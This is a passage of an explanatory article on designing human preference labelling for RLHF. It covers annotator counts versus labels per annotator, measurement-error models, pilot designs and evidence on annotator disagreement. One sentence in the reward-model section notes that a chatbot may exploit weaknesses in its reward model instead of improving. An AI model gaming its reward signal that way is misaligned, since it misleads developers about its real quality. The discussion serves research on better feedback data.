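# More annotators or more labels per annotator when collecting human preference data

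## What is being bought with a labelling budget

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. A company that builds a chatbot pays annotators (also called raters or labellers) to read responses and record which one is better or how harmful a text is. Each judgement is a label. With a fixed budget, the company can buy a few labels from each of many annotators or many labels from each of a few. The better choice depends on how much annotators consistently differ from one another, how often a single annotator answers the same question differently, and what the company wants the labels to estimate.

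### From comparisons to a reward model

Most preference labels come from comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's conversations with 21 language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model replies "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking the latest sources because officeholders can change. The annotator prefers the Ramaphosa reply. Comparing replies is easier than writing an ideal one, and it works for qualities such as tone or politeness that have no single correct wording. Some projects also ask how strong the preference is. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset from NVIDIA, gave annotators six grades of preference and a seventh option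 for pairs with an invalid response.

A comparison yields only a winner. To turn many winners into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

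Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these chances, because only the differences between scores matter. Developers fit the formula by searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

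A reward model extends these scores to responses that nobody has compared. Developers usually take a trained language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. They then train the whole network on the comparisons. Once it works, the chatbot generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual objective is to maximise

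E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y a response, π the chatbot in training and π_ref the version it started from. KL measures how far the two versions have drifted apart, and τ sets the price of drifting. Without that penalty, as Liu and colleagues explain, the chatbot may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. Even with it, a habit that the annotators share, such as favouring long answers, can carry over into the chatbot. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, skips the reward model and trains the chatbot on the comparisons themselves, so it depends on the same labels.

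The Bradley–Terry formula gives each response a score but has no term for the annotator. If 60% of the labels on a pair favour A, the fitted gap between the scores is about 0.41, whether ten annotators each waver and choose A six times in ten, or six always choose A and four always choose B. If everyone wavers in this way, it hardly matters who does the labelling. If the pool splits into firm camps, a company that hires two people could easily hire both from the same camp and never learn that the other exists. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists the standard procedure's assumptions: that each annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining labels recovers the true signal when annotators disagree.

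Safety ratings are the other main kind of label. The annotator judges one text at a time, on a scale or with a yes or no. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale and a request for help with trafficking children marked the top; participants placed everything else by their own values. Ratings reveal differences in annotators' severity that comparisons hide. A severe annotator gives low marks to everything, which shifts ratings but cancels out of a comparison because the same person judges both responses. Comparisons still reflect preferences that favour one response over the other, such as a liking for brevity.

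### Five counts and two separate questions

Five numbers describe any labelling plan. A is the number of annotators and m the number of labels each one gives. N is the number of items, where an item is a pair of responses or a single text to rate, and K is the number of labels each item receives. B is the total number of labels. In a balanced plan, where every annotator does the same amount of work and every item gets the same number of labels, B = A × m = N × K. Here are three ways to spend 12,000 labels:

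| Plan | A (annotators) | m (labels per annotator) | N (items) | K (labels per item) | B (total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large pool, one label per item | 2,000 | 6 | 12,000 | 1 | 12,000 |
| Small pool, one label per item | 40 | 300 | 12,000 | 1 | 12,000 |
| Small pool, four labels per item | 40 | 300 | 3,000 | 4 | 12,000 |

The number of people who label each item (K) is different from the total number of annotators (A), though the two are easily confused because both sound like "using more annotators". Going from one label per item to four, with the pool held at 40, collects more opinions on each item from the same 40 people, but 9,000 fewer items get labelled. Increasing the pool from 40 annotators to 2,000 instead leaves every item with a single label. The only arithmetical constraint between the two numbers is that K cannot exceed A if nobody labels an item twice.

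Hate-speech datasets use both arrangements. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of such datasets, found 47 in which every annotator labelled every example, so A equalled K. In another 29, only some of the pool labelled each example. Most of these used two annotators per example, with pools ranging from three to 50 people. Readers can therefore infer very little from "two annotators per example" about how many people shaped the dataset.

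Statisticians call a design crossed when every annotator labels every item. *PluriHarms* is crossed, with A and K both 100, m and N both 150, and B 15,000. Its 15,000 labels therefore cover only 150 prompts. The arithmetic also treats every label as costing the same, which is a simplification because recruiting, screening and training a new annotator costs money before the first label is given.

### Why two labels on the same item differ

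Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a model of measurement error from psychology and survey research to labelling. They write the label Y that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t as

Y_ijt ~ f(μ_j + δ_ij, β_j, ρ_i, σ_ijt)

where μ_j is the interpretation of the item that people share. The other four terms are sources of variation.

Item ambiguity, β_j, makes labelling harder for any annotator. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which examines disagreements in two preference datasets, gives the example of the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server". One response describes what a database server is like, while the other starts to act as one. The prompt supports both interpretations, and hiring different annotators would not make it clearer.

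An annotator's general tendency, ρ_i, carries over from one item to the next. Another prompt in the same collection is about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the two responses are 356 and 53 words long. An annotator who likes brevity picks the shorter one, and will probably do the same on the next hundred prompts.

An annotator may also have a particular reading of a particular item, δ_ij. Chew and colleagues imagine two people who each judge the remark "You're being ridiculous" twice. One calls it offensive both times and the other calls it inoffensive both times, and neither is being careless. We can't tell from this remark alone whether the first annotator objects to it in particular or is strict about everything. To find out, we need her labels on other items and an annotator identifier, a persistent anonymous code attached to each person's labels, to show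 which labels are hers.

Within-annotator noise, σ_ijt, is the variation in one person's answers to the same question on different occasions. A tired or distracted annotator may mark "Venus is closer to the Sun than the Earth is" true one day and false the next, despite knowing that it is true. The effect can be large for preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same response 68% of the time.

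A simple disagreement rate does not show why annotators disagree. MultiPref is a dataset of 10,461 comparisons in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judge each pair on a five-point scale. Jha (2026) found in *Whose Gold?* that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the items. Unclear prompts, inconsistent experts, or experts with firm and opposite tastes could all produce that figure. Clearer prompts reduce ambiguity and extra labels average out noise, but neither corrects the bias of a small pool of annotators who happen to like long answers.

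### When a stable difference is an error

Whether a stable difference between annotators counts as a mistake depends on the target, that is, on what the labels are supposed to estimate.

When the target is a factual answer, annotator-specific bias is easy to identify. An annotator who firmly believes that Zuma is still president will get the question wrong every time, and would make fewer errors if they answered less consistently.

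A written policy works much the same way, except that the company sets the standard. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, uses the example of InstructGPT, the instruction-following model that OpenAI described in 2022. OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They wrote the instructions, settled hard cases in a shared chat room, and screened applicants partly by agreement with their own labels, with a soft cut-off at 75%. When the goal is to match a policy, an annotator who is more lenient than the policy is wrong, even if most of the public would agree with them.

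The judgement of a population is a different target, which *Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines as an average over people. Let p_h(x) be the probability that person h prefers response B on item x. The population's preference is then p*(x) = E_h[p_h(x)], the mean over everyone in the population. If 70% of people always prefer the long answer to the necklace question and 30% always prefer the short one, the correct estimate is that 70% prefer the long one. Filtering out the other 30% as unreliable would move the estimate to 100%.

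Under this target, a stable difference between annotators is no longer an error in the label, but it can still cause an error in the estimate, because the result depends on who was hired. Five people drawn at random from that population have about a 17% chance of including nobody from the 30% who prefer the short answer. If that happens, no number of further labels from those five would reveal the missing group.

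Ordinary cleaning steps can determine the target without anyone stating it. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels per pair, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped the pair if those three were still far apart. This is reasonable if there is a correct answer to find, but it discards some of the disagreement if the aim is to measure how opinion divides. Instructions can also leave the target vague. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, which Coyne points out they could have read as a question about company policy, community standards or their own views. He thinks such vagueness may partly explain why annotators often disagree. He advises splitting the task into dimensions and choosing a target for each. That seems right to me for common cases like the South African question, where accuracy is a matter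 of fact and the length of the reply is a matter of taste. Who ought to have a say in the matters of taste is a further, political question.

### What dataset builders do now

Existing preference datasets vary far more in the number of annotators than in the number of labels per item. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Meta's Community Alignment dataset and compares it with PRISM and HH, the helpfulness and harmlessness preference data that Anthropic released in 2022. The table also includes MultiPref, which had 227 annotators according to *ResponseRank* (2025).

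| Dataset | Annotators | Comparisons per annotator | Labels per item | Individual annotators' labels available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 115 | about 1,470 (mean) | 1 | No |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 19 (median) | 1 | Yes |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 67 (median) | 10 or more annotators on 2,582 prompts | Yes |
| MultiPref | 227 | about 184 (mean) | 4 | Yes |

HH and PRISM have the same K but very different values of m. One label per item seems to be the norm, since *ResponseRank* randomly draws one of MultiPref's four labels for each item to imitate typical RLHF collection. Some projects recruit many annotators and give each of them little work. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI agents handle private information, limited each of its 599 annotators to one batch of six samples. HelpSteer3-Preference combines a large pool of annotators with several labels per item. It has more than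 6,400 annotators and 40,476 pairs, or roughly 19 retained labels per person.

Human labels now often serve as a guide for machine labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), human annotators verified a comparatively small set of pairs, and language models labelled further pairs using those as examples. An automatic stage with no human labelling then extended the selection to 26 million pairs. A bias shared by a few annotators could spread to far more pairs than they ever saw, which makes the choice of annotators matter more.

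Some preference datasets lack annotator identifiers. Without them, separate labels can show that people disagreed about an item, but not that the same person keeps disagreeing in the same direction. Jha wanted to compare groups of annotators across four datasets but could use only two, because PRISM never has two people judge the same item and HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, came with combined scores and no annotator identity. Zhang, Wang and colleagues later released HelpSteer2's individual labels for their study of disagreement.

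Published descriptions of annotation tasks often omit annotator training and guidelines. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 language-processing papers published from 2018 to 2025. The papers stated how annotators were recruited for 90.4% of the tasks and how many items were labelled for 86.0%, but they described annotator training for only 18.7% and released guidelines for 34.1%. Because the search favoured papers that emphasised annotation, the rates across the field may well be lower.

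## Running a pilot that separates annotator differences from noise

A company that wants to know how its annotators vary usually has to measure this itself, because in the most widely used preference datasets the same person rarely judges the same output twice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* explains that a single answer, given under one set of conditions, can't show whether the annotator holds a settled preference or just happened to answer that way. A pilot solves this problem with a modest number of labels, arranged so that each source of variation shows up in a different comparison.

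### The design, step by step

Suppose the pilot has 30 annotators and 60 pairs of responses. The annotators and prompts should come from the same sources as the main project's. Every annotator labels all 60 pairs in their own random order, with the two responses randomly placed on the left or right. This crossed block takes 1,800 labels.

A few days later, every annotator labels 20 of those pairs again, mixed in with ordinary work. The annotators can't see their earlier choices, and the two responses in each pair swap sides. These repeats add 600 labels, bringing the total to 2,400, a fifth of the 12,000-label budget in the earlier example. The labels from the crossed block can still go into the training data.

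Several recent projects besides *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* have used parts of this design. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate how similar two responses were and repeated pairs after a substantial delay with the order reversed. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) studied what people want household robots to do and repeated the same 20 scenarios for every participant. Using the same items for everyone matters because otherwise an annotator who drew the hardest items would look less consistent than the rest.

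Reversing the order of the two responses when a pair is repeated helps identify annotators who tend to click on one side. If the order stayed the same, someone who always picked the left-hand response would appear perfectly consistent.

Each label should be recorded with an annotator identifier, the time, the session and the position of each response. An annotator should keep the same identifier through the crossed block, the repeats and the main project, so that the company can check whether the tendencies it found in the pilot persist.

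| Part of the pilot | What it reveals | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| All annotators label the same items | Differences between annotators with the items held constant | A strict annotator is indistinguishable from one who received a batch of unusually harmful texts |
| Annotators repeat some items | Within-annotator noise | A slip is indistinguishable from a firm personal reading of the item |
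| Response order reversed | Habits of picking one side | A habit of clicking left passes for a preference |
| Annotator identifiers | Tendencies that carry over from item to item | Nobody can link a person's labels on different items |

Some pilots also include catch items. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* showed annotators pairs of identical responses to test whether they noticed. The company should set the rule for excluding people before it looks at the results. If it removes the least consistent annotators from the pilot but hires without the same filter, the pilot will understate the noise in the main project.

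### Estimating each source of variation

For a numerical rating, we can write the measurement model of Chew and colleagues as a sum:

label = overall average + item + annotator + annotator's reading of the item + noise

Chew and colleagues write the annotator term as ρ_i, the reading as δ_ij and the noise as σ_ijt. (Here ρ_i is one person's tendency, unlike the annotator correlation, ρ without a subscript, which describes a whole pool.) The item term combines the shared interpretation μ_j with the item's ambiguity β_j. Both belong to the same item, so labels alone give only their sum. Chew and colleagues therefore also use other information about each item, such as its sentence length and whether annotators accepted more than one answer as valid.

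A mixed-effects model treats each term as a random draw from its own distribution and estimates that distribution's variance. It can estimate these variances separately because different pairs of labels share different terms. In the made-up example below, the total variance of the ratings is 100, and the covariance measures how much two labels vary together.

| Two labels from | Terms in common | Covariance |
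|---|---|---|
| Different annotators, same item | Item | 30 |
| Same annotator, different items | Annotator | 15 |
| Same annotator, same item, two occasions | Item, annotator, reading | 70 |

The first two rows give an item variance of 30 and an annotator variance of 15. Subtracting both from 70 leaves 25 for differences in how annotators read particular items. The remaining 30 of the total variance of 100 is within-annotator noise.

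A pilot without repeats can't provide the third row. It still shows that 55 points of variance belong to neither the items nor the annotators' general tendencies, but it can't divide them into readings and noise. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, had only one score for each combination of conditions, so it had to treat the highest-order interaction and pure error as a single residual. One of Chew and colleagues' models had the same limit. Each annotator had reviewed their own earlier label only once, so the model combined unstable interpretations and momentary lapses in one term.

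Standard software fits these models. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, a study in which people rated images and saw some of them more than once, used the R package lme4. Adapted to a labelling pilot, its formula is roughly:

label ~ 1 + (1|annotator) + (1|item) + (1|annotator:item) + (1|session) + (1|annotator:session) + (1|item:session)

Each bracketed term in the model has one variance to estimate. The session term captures a shift shared by all annotators, such as harsher ratings in the second session, and annotator:session captures one person having an unusually harsh day. With only two sessions, it's safer to estimate the shared shift as an ordinary coefficient, because two values provide very little information about a variance.

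When an annotator chooses between two responses, the same terms add up to a hidden preference for one of them, and a logistic curve converts that preference into the probability of choosing it. The variances are therefore on the log-odds scale and can't be compared directly with percentages of labels.

Educational testers have used this approach for decades and call it generalizability theory. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) explains that a first study estimates how much each source contributes to the variation in scores, and a second uses those estimates to choose how many raters and tasks to pay for.

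### A quick check for binary choices

For binary choices, two disagreement rates are enough for a first estimate. Take one pair of responses and let p_h be the probability that annotator h picks response B. If h answers twice, the two answers differ with probability 2p_h(1 − p_h). Averaging over annotators gives the self-disagreement rate:

W = 2 · E[p_h(1 − p_h)]

Now take two different annotators at random. If p̄ is the average of p_h, they disagree with probability:

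D = 2 · p̄(1 − p̄)

Subtracting the first from the second leaves

D − W = 2 · (E[p_h²] − p̄²) = 2 · Var(p_h)

The extra disagreement between people is therefore twice the variance of their choice probabilities, which is zero if everyone has the same probability of picking B. Dividing by D gives the share of disagreement that comes from stable differences:

stable share = 1 − W/D = 1 − (self-disagreement ÷ disagreement between people)

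If annotators contradict themselves on 15% of repeated items and two different annotators disagree 30% of the time, then the share of disagreement that comes from stable differences between annotators, rather than noise, is 1 − 0.15/0.30, or one half.

The formula separates the two pools that look identical under the Bradley–Terry model. In both, 60% of labels favour response A and two random annotators disagree 48% of the time. If every annotator picks A six times in ten, they also disagree with themselves 48% of the time, and the stable share is zero. If 60% of annotators always pick A and the rest always pick B, nobody disagrees with themselves and the stable share is one.

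Both rates should come from the same annotators and items, and each should be averaged over the items before dividing, because the ratio for a single item is very erratic. Both should also compare labels given with the two responses in opposite orders. Otherwise, a common habit of clicking left would raise self-disagreement more than disagreement between people, making the estimated stable share too low. For ratings, average squared differences can replace the disagreement rates.

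### Why the stable share is an upper bound

The stable share includes everything an annotator would repeat on the same item, but only some of it carries over to other items. Across hundreds of items, an annotator's readings of particular items raise some labels and lower others, whereas general strictness shifts them all in the same direction.

In the made-up ratings above, annotators' general tendencies have a variance of 15, their readings of particular items 25 and noise 30. The quick check would give a stable share of (15 + 25)/70, or 57%. But if an annotator labels m different items, the variance of their average departure from the other annotators is:

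15 + (25 + 30)/m

This is 70 for one item and about 15.6 for 100 items. Nearly all of the 15.6 comes from the general tendency, which averages out only across different annotators. The relevant share for choosing between more annotators and more labels from each is therefore 15/70, or 21%, and the 57% figure is an upper bound. Annotators' readings of particular items matter more when the aim is to estimate how opinion divides on each item.

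Simply counting repeated labels does not separate annotator differences that hold across items from those specific to certain items. *Who and What?* (2026), an analysis of text labelling, suggests that this distinction matters in practice. It attributes much of the variation to individual differences on certain items, more than to annotator characteristics or the items alone.

### Leniency and feature weights

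The most obvious general tendency in ratings is leniency, but its meaning is unclear. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* notes that a person who gives high attractiveness ratings may find more people attractive or may just use the scale differently. The study therefore measured personal taste only from the interaction between person and item.

If annotator i adds a constant leniency c_i to every score, it cancels out of a comparison:

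(r_A + c_i) − (r_B + c_i) = r_A − r_B

A weight on a feature of the responses does not disappear. Suppose annotator i also adds w_i for every 100 words of length. The log-odds of choosing A become

(r_A − r_B) + w_i · (length_A − length_B)

with length measured in hundreds of words. The variance to estimate is then that of w_i: how much annotators differ in the weight they give to length. Statisticians call this a random slope. A company can estimate one for refusals in the same way, by scoring a pair +1 if only A refuses the request, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise.

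Suppose annotators' weights on length have a standard deviation of 0.3. In the necklace example, one response was 303 words longer than the other. An otherwise undecided annotator whose weight is one standard deviation above zero would pick the longer response 71% of the time. The same weight has no effect when the two responses are equally long. Differences in how annotators weigh a feature therefore matter more when many of the project's pairs differ on that feature.

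This also affects how to code the labels. When the software assigns A and B at random, "chose A" has no consistent meaning across pairs, so analyzing it would reveal hardly any annotator tendency even if annotators had strong tastes. Recoding each label as "chose the longer response" makes the tendency visible. If one annotator picks the longer response in 42 of the 60 crossed pairs and another in 24, response quality can't explain the gap, because both saw the same pairs. Noise can explain some of it, since the standard error of each count is up to about four.

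*Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026) estimated such weights in a small crossed design. Eight language models each summarised the same 290 sentences in emojis, and three Bangla speakers rated the summaries on a five-point scale. One annotator's ratings rose by 0.33 points for every extra emoji and another's by 0.09, while the third's showed no clear effect.

Some models that let annotators differ still can't represent two who want opposite things. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) adds an offset and a slope for each expert to a Bradley–Terry model and limits the slope to between 0.5 and 2. The slope can make one expert's choices more decisive than another's, but it can't reverse a preference because it's always positive.

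Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, offers a way to test which kind of difference is present by comparing models of how people judge faces, artworks, photographs and jokes. The simplest model predicted the same judgements for everyone. The next let people weight shared features more or less strongly, another let some people reverse a preference, and the most flexible added personal deviations for individual items. He tested each model on people outside the training data, often using only 10 to 20 of a person's judgements to predict the rest. A labelling pilot can do the same by holding back some of each annotator's labels and checking whether personal weights on length or refusal help predict them. If they do, the difference carries over to new items.

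Comparisons don't remove every difference in how people use a scale, and higher agreement on comparisons can have other causes. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the same experts judged the same Chinese paintings by rating and by comparison. They agreed more when comparing, with a Kendall's W of 0.795 against 0.697 for ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. But Kendall's W uses only each expert's ranking, so an expert who rated every painting higher by the same amount could not have lowered the figure for ratings. A more likely cause is that a five-point scale leaves many of the 50 paintings in each category tied.

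### How a pilot can mislead

Having too few annotators is the most serious problem, and labelling more items does not fix it. Suppose each person labels so many items that we know their tendency exactly, and that tendencies follow a bell curve. With three annotators, the 95% confidence interval for the variance between people still runs from about a quarter of the estimate to nearly 40 times it. With 30 annotators, it runs from 0.6 to 1.8 times the estimate. Sadab and Sakhawat found that dropping one annotator from a panel of three changed the top-ranked language model in two cases out of three. Chew and colleagues, who had four annotators, recommend more annotators, more crossing and more repeats.

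A small pilot can produce a negative variance estimate, since the estimates come from subtraction. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability* follows the usual practice of setting these to zero, but such a zero is weak evidence that annotators are alike. The uncertainty is also lopsided, so a single "plus or minus" figure describes it poorly. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* omits standard errors for this reason. It's more useful to recompute the variances on many random resamples of the annotators, keeping each person's labels together, and report the range.

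The estimates are also specific to the pool of annotators that produced them. Higashi found that a much smaller share of people had taste in art opposite to the majority's when a different group judged the same works. You may therefore learn little about crowdworkers from a pilot with in-house staff.

Annotators who remember their earlier answers look more consistent than they are. Suppose true self-disagreement is 15%, but on a third of the repeats annotators remember their first choice and repeat it. Measured self-disagreement falls to 10%. If different annotators disagree 30% of the time, the estimated share of disagreement due to stable differences between them rises from one half to two thirds. A longer delay reduces the problem, but over several weeks annotators may learn the guidelines better or change their minds, and those changes would be counted as noise. Repeating some items after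 three days and others after three weeks would show how much the delay matters.

Annotators can be perfectly consistent without understanding the question as intended. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* gives the example of people who read "helpful" as "informative", "emotionally supportive" or "actionable". Each could give the same answers every time, and the pilot would record a stable difference in preference when the instruction was actually unclear. Interviewing a few annotators about how they read the criteria is a cheap way to check for this.

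Agreement statistics cause a different kind of confusion, because they compress several sources of variation into one number. An intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variance that labels in the same group have in common. The version that researchers usually report, ICC(2,1), groups labels by item:

ICC(2,1) = item variance ÷ total variance

In the made-up ratings, the ICC is 30/100, or 0.30. It would also be 0.30 if annotators had no stable differences and noise accounted for the other 70. The first case requires more annotators, but in the second, more labels from the same annotators could be enough. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists each rated 360 chatbot responses once, and the overall ICC(2,1) was 0.27. The paper describes the other 73% as rater disagreement and measurement error. Differences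 in the psychiatrists' average scores show that some of that 73% is stable, but without repeat ratings the researchers could not measure how much of the rest is.

Setting a budget requires the intraclass correlation (ICC) that groups labels by annotator, which is the annotator correlation ρ. In the made-up ratings, ρ is 15/100, or 0.15. A published ICC probably groups labels by item instead, which would make it the wrong value to use for ρ.

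Other common statistics have the same limitation. Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement between annotators with the disagreement expected by chance, and a low value can come from noise, leniency or opposite tastes. Pearson correlation ignores constant leniency. For example, two of Sadab and Sakhawat's annotators had a correlation of 0.17 but an alpha of −0.11, slightly worse than chance. Cronbach's alpha rises with sample size and ignores variation within a person, according to *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* (Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri, 2024).

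The formula for the stable share requires the same measure of agreement within annotators and between them. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* reports a different measure for each. Every repeated rating fell within one point of the original on a five-point scale, while Krippendorff's alpha between annotators was only 0.37 for overall similarity. The annotators may have been individually consistent but had different standards. However, the two figures can't be used in the formula, because "within one point" is a lenient test and alpha is a strict one.

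## Stable differences between annotators: the evidence

Each study below covers only part of the pilot just described. Some researchers test whether a reward model trained on one group's choices can predict another group's. Others compare annotators' average scores, or estimate variances from many people's judgements of the same texts. Results vary widely, partly because annotators differ more on some tasks than on others and partly because researchers measure different things.

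### Preference labels

The best-known evidence that differences between annotators can be small comes from InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) had about 40 contractors rank four to nine responses to each prompt. They split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. The reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of choices by the group left out and 72.4% of choices by the groups they were trained on. An appendix reverses the two figures, but the main text describes the result for new annotators as "a small decrease".

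The 40 annotators could have had different tastes and still produced a gap of 2.8 points. Each reward model was trained on labels from roughly 32 people, so any one person supplied about 3% of them. Suppose half of the annotators always chose the longer response and half always chose the shorter one. A reward model trained on 16 from each half would learn no overall preference about length, so it would predict the choices of the other eight no worse than those of the 32 it was trained on.

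The experiment showed that about 32 members of this pool could stand in for the remaining eight. This is evidence for small pools, because it suggests that a few dozen people can be enough when they come from the same source and follow the same instructions. We can't infer from it how a reward model trained on five of them would have performed, or how well any of them represented the public.

The researchers also hired a second set of annotators from the same vendors. These annotators had labelled none of the training data and had not taken the screening test, but they ranked the finished models much as the training annotators did. This was an easier test, though. The training annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and people with quite different tastes could agree about such a large improvement.

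The annotators may have been alike for reasons other than screening, such as detailed instructions and a shared chat room for questions. The unscreened newcomers agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened annotators. The two groups may have judged different comparisons, so we can't conclude that screening lowered agreement, but there is no sign that it raised agreement.

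The reward models in this test had 6 billion parameters and date from 2022. A larger model might learn subtler habits of the annotators it trains on. Researchers can now run the same kind of test on the much larger and more varied annotator pools of PRISM and Community Alignment.

When annotators score responses instead of choosing between them, they can also differ in how they use the scale. *PEBS* (2026), which proposes a way to calibrate reward models to individual annotators, points out that this happens with 0–100 scores. Pooling the scores trains the reward model to match an average annotator who resembles no actual one. Converting each person's scores into comparisons removes differences in leniency. But if the comparisons still count the size of the gap between two responses, differences in how widely people spread their scores remain.

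### Safety labels

Annotators differ much more in some safety studies, even after training. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, the three psychiatrists practised with the rating guide for 90 minutes, then scored eight qualities of each response on five-point scales. The reliability of a single psychiatrist's rating, measured by ICC(2,1), ranged from 0.295 for active listening to 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly a response sets out the chatbot's limits).

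Experts A and C differed consistently in their ratings for boundaries. C gave 332 of the 360 chatbot responses a score of 2. A used scores of 3, 4 and 5, and C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that A scored 4. In an interview, C explained that a response earned a high score only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. More ratings from A and C would only have repeated this difference.

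C had the lowest average across all eight scales combined, at 3.64 compared with 4.19 for A, but gave the highest scores for the severity and likelihood of harm, averaging 4.73 and 4.78. The meaning of those harm scores is unclear, because the paper first describes 5 as the best score on every scale and later treats high harm scores as signs of greater harm. Under either reading, C was not simply a severe annotator, since raising all of C's ratings by a constant would bring them closer to A's on boundaries but push them further away on harm.

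The psychiatrists also disagreed more about some dangerous topics. Their scores differed by an average of 0.60 points on responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 points on responses about ADHD. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.02 to 0.26 points, so it is probably real but could be very small. Responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations produced slightly more disagreement than those about suicide, although the paper's abstract calls suicide and self-harm the most divisive category.

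Jafari and colleagues argue that neither averaging nor a larger pool can resolve these differences. This is true if resolving them means getting the psychiatrists to agree. A larger pool would still produce a steadier average. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of k annotators is:

reliability of the average = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

With the overall ICC of 0.269, the average rating of three psychiatrists has a reliability of 0.53. Averaging eleven would raise it to 0.80, if the additional eight came from the same population as the first three. The researchers object that such an average may not match any psychiatrist's actual view of good care.

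How much this matters depends on what the labels are meant to capture. A company with a written policy could settle most of the dispute about boundaries by stating whether responses must mention that they come from an AI. A company that wants to know what psychiatrists think needs to find out how common C's standard is, and three people are far too few for that.

The results also depended on which chatbot wrote the responses. Disagreement about boundaries averaged 0.92 points for GPT-5's responses and 0.76 points for Grok-4's, the next highest. A pilot that uses one model's responses may therefore give the wrong estimates for another's.

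DICES, a much larger dataset, contains ordinary annotators' ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 2.5 million ratings of 1,340 conversations, with frequent disagreement. Between 60 and 104 people judged each conversation. In the last phase, all 104 annotators judged the same 350 conversations, which makes that part a crossed design.

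Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, fitted mixed-effects models to the DICES labels from 252 annotators. A model whose only inputs were the identities of the annotator and the conversation accounted for 59% of the variance on its underlying scale. This figure combines differences between annotators with differences between conversations, so it does not estimate the annotator correlation. The other 41% includes differences in how individual annotators read particular conversations, as well as within-annotator noise.

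These estimates exclude 31 annotators whom the researchers judged unreliable, in some cases partly because they disagreed unusually often with everyone else. Manual checks may have confirmed that these annotators were careless, but filtering on disagreement can also make the pool look more uniform than it is.

The other choice works in the opposite direction, because it can magnify small differences in strictness. Annotators answered between 16 and 24 safety questions about each conversation, and the researchers counted the conversation as unsafe if a person gave even one "unsafe" answer. If one annotator marked any given question unsafe 1% of the time and another did so 3% of the time, then over 16 independent questions the first would call 15% of conversations unsafe and the second 39%.

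Homan and colleagues also tested whether some annotators react more strongly than others to severity, using conversations that experts had graded from benign to extreme. One model gave each annotator a personal baseline, and a second also gave each annotator a personal response to severity. The second model predicted better, but the share of variance explained rose only from 55.0% to 55.2%. On this evidence, differences in how annotators react to severity add little once a model accounts for each person's general strictness.

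*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) studied responsiveness to severity in more detail, but for groups of people. Crowd annotators had scored pairs of prompts and AI-generated images from 0 (harmless) to 4 (completely harmful). Trained annotators had judged the same pairs safe or unsafe under written guidelines. For each pair, the researchers took the most common crowd score within each of 30 groups defined by ethnicity, age and gender.

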